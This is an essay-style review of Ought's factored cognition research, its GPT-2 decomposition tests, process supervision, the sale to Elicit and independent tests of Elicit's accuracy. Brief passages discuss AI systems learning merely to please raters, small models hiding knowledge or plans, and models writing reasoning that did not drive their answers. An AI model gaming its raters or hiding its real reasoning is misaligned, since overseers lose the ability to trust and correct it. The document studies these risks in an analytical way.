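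Another commenter pointed out that companies keep hiring because larger groups achieve more. Wentworth agreed that many tasks can be split up, but he doubted that people could solve alignment without meeting at least one sub-problem where splitting it would miss something crucial. Ought's experiments are far from settling this. They support his pessimism about strangers with a few minutes each and no agreed method, but they don't show how well people could do with a carefully designed procedure and long practice.

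### Why the updates stopped

Around 2023, Wei Dai commented on Evans's post to ask whether the claim-tree study had been Ought's last update on these experiments. He thought the results were inconclusive and could not find the further experiments Ought had talked about. He asked what had happened and what it implied for alignment approaches based on factored cognition. Nobody replied, and the post has no other comments.

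Ought came closest to answering Wentworth in its *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session held on 9 August 2022, four days after his post. Ought called his criticism an interesting perspective and said that choosing the right task for its early experiments had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. When an experiment failed, it was hard to tell whether the mechanism didn't work or a simpler task would have been a better test. The findings seemed to depend heavily on the task and unlikely to hold up in real use. By the time of the AMA, Ought was building a product, which gave it a clearer idea of which tasks to study.

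## From language-model tests to Elicit

While participants were still judging album reviews in 2019, Ought tested whether a language model could do the splitting. Ought wanted to keep its experiments close to what machine learning would eventually need, and to estimate when machines could replace the participants. William Saunders, who joined in May, led this work, so most of it probably came after the fund's second payout.

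### The GPT-2 tests

One system answered questions from a dataset called Complex Web Questions. A typical question asks where the river that rises at Shannon Pot ends, so one has to find out which river that is and then where it ends. Ought trained GPT-2 to split questions into sub-questions like these, and the system searched Google for each one and combined the results. Ought reported that the system answered about 30% of the questions correctly, but gave no score for a system that didn't split them, so the figure doesn't show how much splitting helped.

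The other test used estimation questions like the one about the frog's cells. GPT-2's steps matched the ones people had written 15% of the time. This measure is harsh, because there is often more than one good way to split a question. But GPT-2 also needed a lot of help, since it learned the task only from examples in a rigid format, with a separate line for each quantity and for the formula combining them.

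Ought then studied how much data it would need to do better. On small splitting tasks, it found a pattern already known from other machine-learning problems, in which each halving of a model's error requires multiplying the data by a fixed factor. If that factor were 10, three halvings would take 1,000 times as many examples. Ought called its results "weak" evidence that training language models to split tasks might be promising, which seems right.

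### Why Ought built a product

Ought stopped its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and built Elicit, according to Ought (2020). Elicit began as a forecasting tool. Someone predicting the number of Ebola deaths could enter probabilities for a few ranges, and Elicit would draw the full curve and show what else those numbers implied. The user did nearly all the thinking, but Ought hoped that language models would gradually take it over, first by suggesting sub-questions and eventually by proposing whole arguments for the user to check.

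Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) gives two reasons for automating this work. One is that few people can pay trained forecasters. The other came from Ought's original problem. A system that imitates people probably won't become much better than they are, and a system that learns from results can't rely on long-term forecasts, because their results take too long to arrive. Ought expected to need factored cognition, factored evaluation or debate to get past both limits. It admitted that these methods were unproven and hoped forecasting would be a good place to try them.

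Elicit soon moved away from forecasting. In its August 2022 question-and-answer session, Ought explained that a lack of good research was a bigger problem for many forecasts than poor software. By then Elicit was a tool for finding and summarising academic papers, with about 10,000 monthly users, up from about 1,500 that spring.

Besides making tasks easier to choose, a product would bring in users who cared about good reasoning. Ought also hoped a successful product would lead other developers to copy its methods out of self-interest. But it saw a risk that the best way to improve a product might be to use a larger model, which would teach Ought nothing about alignment. It added that a for-profit company would probably find such trade-offs harder.

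### Process supervision

By 2022 Ought described its approach as process supervision, which means checking or training an AI system on the steps of its reasoning rather than only on its final result. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), which its website lists as *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, uses the example of someone deciding whether to take iron supplements. A system trained on outcomes would learn to give whatever answers earned high ratings. A system built on process would search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard those with a high risk of bias and summarise the rest. A person could check each of these steps without knowing the right answer.

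Ought hoped this would help with questions whose outcomes arrive too late, and keep systems from learning merely to please their raters. Factored cognition supplies the steps by breaking a question into simpler ones. For example, the question of whether a study was double-blind (neither participants nor researchers knew who got which treatment) leads to whether it used a placebo, and then to whether a particular paragraph mentions one. A small model can answer that last question, and a person can easily check the answer.

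One participant in the question-and-answer session doubted that this would be enough, because the small models might have bad aims of their own, or the whole system might be extremely good at pursuing something nobody wanted. Ought replied that a small model with a narrow task has less room to hide knowledge or plans, and that its developers can test it more thoroughly. This is plausible for the individual models, but it doesn't settle the worry about the whole system, since someone still has to know that the steps together produce a good answer.

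Ought also acknowledged that a developer can almost always raise a system's score by training all its parts together, and that systems trained this way had replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. This training also makes the parts harder to understand. For instance, a step meant to assess a study's quality could drift towards favouring studies that lead to popular answers. Ought thought it was "up in the air" which tasks would be done by structured systems and which by systems trained as a whole.

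### Testing the approach on scientific papers

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes Ought's most detailed test with language models, which aimed to make Elicit answer questions about research papers more accurately. The baseline was the version of Elicit then in use, which ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance and gave the top one to text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, to write the answer.

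To improve on it, a developer ran the program on papers with known answers and looked for the step that had failed. Ought built a tool called ICE for this, which displays what goes into and comes out of every step. The developer then rewrote the faulty step or split it further, and repeated the process. The final programs did much better than the baseline on papers held back for testing:

| Task | Test items | Baseline accuracy | Final accuracy |
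|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a trial used a placebo | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| List the experiments in a paper | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| List the groups in each trial | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Say how well each group kept to its treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

Some of these samples are small. The gain in describing placebos, for example, was from 5 to 13 correct answers out of 20.

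Most of the improvement came from helping the model find the right text. The baseline misjudged 14 trials on the first task. All of them used a placebo, but the baseline got them wrong because the chosen paragraph didn't make this clear. The final program queried the model about every paragraph and combined the answers. It also imitated expert reasoning by listing the groups in the trial and checking whether one had received a placebo, but this contributed almost nothing. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" reached 94%, though it described only 10% of the placebos correctly.

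Part of the gain on other tasks had little to do with splitting the tasks. On the question of how well groups kept to their treatment, choosing paragraphs better raised accuracy from 53% to 61%, and adding worked examples of good answers then raised it to 70%. Without the examples, adding a step meant to discard unnecessary paragraphs lowered accuracy from 61% to 54%.

The results show that a developer can find and repair faults in a program whose steps are visible. They don't show that a weak judge can supervise a strong expert, because the developer always had the correct answer. The advantage may also shrink as models get better at handling long documents. Putting the paper into the prompt worked about as badly as the baseline on the placebo tasks, but that was with a 2022 model. Reppert and colleagues expected training on outcomes to overtake process supervision unless developers built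 much better tools for process supervision.

### The spin-off

In September 2023, Ought sold its intellectual property to Elicit, a new public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). Most of Ought's staff moved to Elicit. Ought kept an equity stake in Elicit and expected to do very little for the next few years, though it might resume work if Elicit made money for its investors.

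Three directors approved the sale: Paul Christiano, Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt. Ought stated that none of them had a conflict of interest in the new company, and that they had consulted nonprofit lawyers and obtained an independent valuation. These were sensible precautions, but Ought's announcement gave neither the price nor the size of the stake, so outsiders can't judge whether the charity got a good deal. Two of the directors also already had ties to the project. Christiano had been one of its main donors, and Evans had helped write up its research.

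Elicit raised $9 million in its first round, led by the investment firm Fifty Years. The individual investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. The company said more than 200,000 researchers used its product every month.

The directors argued that the sale was the best way to pursue Ought's mission, because a company could raise the money to expand. They also thought the value of the stake made the sale a good financial decision for Ought. Their reasoning fits Ought's hope, stated in April 2022, that a widely used product would help people think through the consequences of their actions.

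A commenter on that April post asked whether Ought should care less about commercial success and focus on designing safe systems. Ought replied that, as a nonprofit, it had no obligation to make a commercially successful product and would pursue one only as far as it helped the mission. Seventeen months later, the product belonged to a company with investors who expected a return. Ought's remark about for-profit companies supports the commenter's concern.

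The commenter also worried that people would use Ought's work for harmful purposes. Ought answered that if Elicit were useful enough to speed up AI development noticeably, it would help safety research just as much. That doesn't follow if more of its users work on making AI more powerful than on making it safe. Ought conceded that it was not yet supporting safety researchers very well but said it was working on this.

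The grants to Ought that the EA Forum lists up to July 2022 total about $9 million, including nearly $800,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Elicit's first investors put in about the same amount. The Long-Term Future Fund provided less than 1% of the grant money, and did so before Elicit existed. Donors had some warning, since Ought wrote in February 2020 that they recognised it as an unusual "research-product hybrid", though this was Ought's description of their views.

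### Elicit as a company

Elicit raised $22 million in its next funding round, at a valuation of $100 million, and reported more than 400,000 monthly users at the time. In October 2026, Elicit claimed on its home page that "over 5 million researchers" trusted it, but this isn't a monthly figure and can't be compared with the earlier ones. Users could search 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trials, have Elicit write reports, or automate much of a systematic review, a study that tries to find and assess all the research on a question.

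In August 2026 the company launched Research Agent, which also searches patents, regulatory databases and a customer's own files. Elicit's examples of its use are mostly drug-industry tasks, such as choosing which diseases to target or designing a vaccine trial. That month, *AI-powered research is now multiplayer* (Mohanty and Annamalai, 2026) introduced ways for teams to share their research methods and work with the agent together. These uses are very different from AI policy and alignment research, which Ought had named among the tasks it most wanted to support.

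Elicit still uses some of Ought's vocabulary. It says its systematic-review product reflects its belief in "process supervision, and factored verification". Its Research Agent covered 76.7% of the key considerations on a benchmark that scores the reasoning behind drug-development decisions, compared with 68.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 Max. Elicit designed both the test and the product. Even if the test is fair, the result doesn't show whether checking the steps produced the advantage, because the agent also has its own data sources and instructions.

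### How accurate Elicit is

Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, gave Elicit the questions behind four published reviews. Elicit selected 500 papers for each question and screened them against the review's criteria. For a review on the harms of vaping, the original reviewers had found 56 eligible papers. Elicit listed 38, of which 14 were among those 56 and another 2 were eligible papers that the reviewers had missed. That made 58 known eligible papers, so the two standard measures for Elicit were:

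- Sensitivity, the share of eligible papers that it found: 16 ÷ 58 = 27.6%.
- Precision, the share of its list that was eligible: 16 ÷ 38 = 42.1%.

Across the four reviews, Elicit's average sensitivity was 39.5%, compared with 94.5% for the original searches. Its precision was higher, at 41.8% compared with 7.55%. The sensitivity figure for the original searches is slightly overstated because it leaves out papers that both the reviewers and Elicit missed. Even so, Elicit's sensitivity was far too low for a systematic review, which has to find nearly all the relevant papers.

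Elicit missed 125 of the papers in the original reviews, and 91 of these were not in its selections of 500 papers. At least 76 of the 91 were in Semantic Scholar, the database it searched, so the main problem was the ranking. Elicit also found 11 eligible papers that the reviewers had missed, which makes it a useful supplement to an ordinary search.

Lau and Golder ran these searches in February and March 2025. In May 2026 Elicit reported that its search had found 95% of the relevant studies in its own evaluation on 994 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous medical reviews. The closest figure from Lau and Golder's test is 53%, the share of the original reviews' papers that were among the 500 Elicit gathered. Both figures could be accurate, because the product had changed a lot by then and users can now gather up to 40,000 papers for one review. But Elicit concedes that its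 AI-based search is less transparent and reproducible than a keyword search, and repeated searches have given different results, according to the AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects studies of such tools.

Elicit did better at extracting data from papers that the user supplies. In August and September 2024, Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues compared it with trained reviewers on seven kinds of information from 20 trials (*Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, 2025). Of the 140 comparisons, Elicit gave more correct information than the reviewers in 41 and the same in 29. It left out something important in 64 and gave different or wrong information in 6. In 19 of the 20 trials, it left out something important about the treatment's effects, which are often what a reader most wants to know.

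Elicit had claimed 94–99% accuracy for extraction. In the independent test, about 96% of the answers did not directly conflict with the reviewers', so the two results are less contradictory than they look. The larger problem was missing information, so Bianchi and colleagues recommended that a person check the output.

Some researchers already work this way. *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages*, a 2026 review, used Elicit to rank 5,000 records on young people and select 20 for closer screening. One researcher then checked all 20, and the team planned conventional searches to extend coverage.

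Judging by this evidence, Elicit is probably useful for a first look at a subject. But neither independent study compared it with a similar system that skips the intermediate steps, so the studies provide no evidence for or against process supervision. Sales and user numbers also provide no such evidence.

### Whether smaller steps make AI easier to check

Research outside Ought provides better evidence on the alignment idea. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* describes two models trained to assess solutions to mathematics problems, one using feedback on each step and the other using only the final answer. The model trained on steps was much more reliable. OpenAI did not know whether this result would hold outside mathematics, where it is often harder to tell whether a step is correct.

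Checking the steps also helps only if they reflect how the system reached its answer. A language model can write out a sensible argument that had little influence on its conclusion. *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model-generated reasoning* reports that this happens less when a model has to answer simpler sub-questions in separate contexts, where it can't see the whole problem. The method was less accurate than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, although it sometimes came close. The improvement in faithfulness is good evidence for limiting what each worker sees, as factored cognition does.

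Good answers to the parts don't guarantee a good answer to the whole, however. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Press and others, which found that when a language model answered all of a question's sub-questions correctly, it still got the question itself wrong about 40% of the time. Someone who checked only the sub-answers would have missed these errors. None of this research put a weak judge in charge of a much stronger system, the case Ought cared about most.

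Alignment researchers have kept working on the idea under other names. *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes in a January 2025 update that the idea is now also called MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". The name describes a system that looks only one step ahead while its overseer considers the longer term. The post traces the idea to the writer Holden Karnofsky, who cited Ought's 2022 essay but said he got the idea mainly from Christiano. Ought therefore helped spread the idea, but Christiano probably deserves more credit for it.
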